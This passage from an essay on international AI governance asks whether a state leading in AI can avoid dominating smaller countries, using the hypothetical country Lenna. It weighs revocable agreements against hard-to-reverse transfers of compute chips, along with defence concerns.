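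An agreement restrains a leader only as long as the leader would lose more than it gained by breaking the agreement. Suppose the leader could gain €50 billion by forcing Lenna and its neighbours to give up their own AI companies, but would lose €80 billion if those countries closed their markets and stopped supplying parts. It will probably keep the agreement. If AI then allows it to make the parts at home, and the loss falls to €20 billion, it will probably break the agreement. A growing lead can therefore remove the protection even if the terms of the agreement stay the same.

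Other kinds of self-binding last longer because they change what the leader has. Suppose the leader owns 70 of the world's 100 units of computing power and moves half of its units to other countries, which then control them. If it breaks the treaty, it keeps 35 units and the others have 65. The 1946 report's plan to spread out the atomic plants used the same idea. Moving the chips would work only if the host countries stuck together and could run them without the leader's help, and the chips contained no hidden switch. Inspectors would also have to make sure the leader wasn't building replacements at home.

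A gift that the giver can't take back can end domination, whatever the giver's motive. Roman masters sometimes freed their slaves out of kindness, and a freedman didn't become a slave again when his old master's mood changed. Likewise, if the leader can't take the chips back, Lenna's freedom could stop depending on the leader's goodwill, even though the leader chose to hand them over.

The objection is therefore strong against promises and licences, but weaker against transfers that would be hard to reverse. Timing matters more than the leader's sincerity, because foreign suppliers can demand such transfers only while the leader still needs what they supply.

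### Does this mean giving up the lead?

It is a lot to ask a state to put half of its AI chips in foreign hands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its treaty would give up the American lead. Critics could say that the conditions for non-domination simply require a superior power to stop being superior.

A power that met these conditions could no longer impose its will on others. But it could still have the best models and the richest companies, just as Pettit's neighbour can keep his private plane so long as it gives him no hold over anyone. A country that wanted its lead to cure diseases or make money would lose part of its income and most of its power to threaten people.

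Defence is a more serious reason to keep the lead. If the United States dispersed its chips and China didn't, Lenna might exchange one superior power for another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming lead. Both are good points. A state that fears permanent inferiority may take desperate risks. But the two powers would still need to give up their advantages together, and each would need to be able to check that the other had done so.

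The less demanding conditions don't have to wait for that. The United States could promise Lenna two years' notice before cutting off its chips or models, let an arbitrator enforce the promise, and stop penalising Lenna for using other suppliers, without giving anything to China. It could even keep a rule against passing advanced chips to Chinese companies, if Lenna had a share in writing the rule and could appeal against decisions made under it. The United States would lose some bargaining power over small countries, but it doesn't need that power for its defence.

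Weapons are harder to divide up in this way. A model that can find flaws in China's military networks can also find them in Lenna's power grid, so the United States can't keep it for use against China without also being able to use it against Lenna. As long as the rivalry lasts, Lenna's safety from such a model will depend on how quickly Lenna can detect an intrusion and how severely it and its allies could retaliate against the United States.
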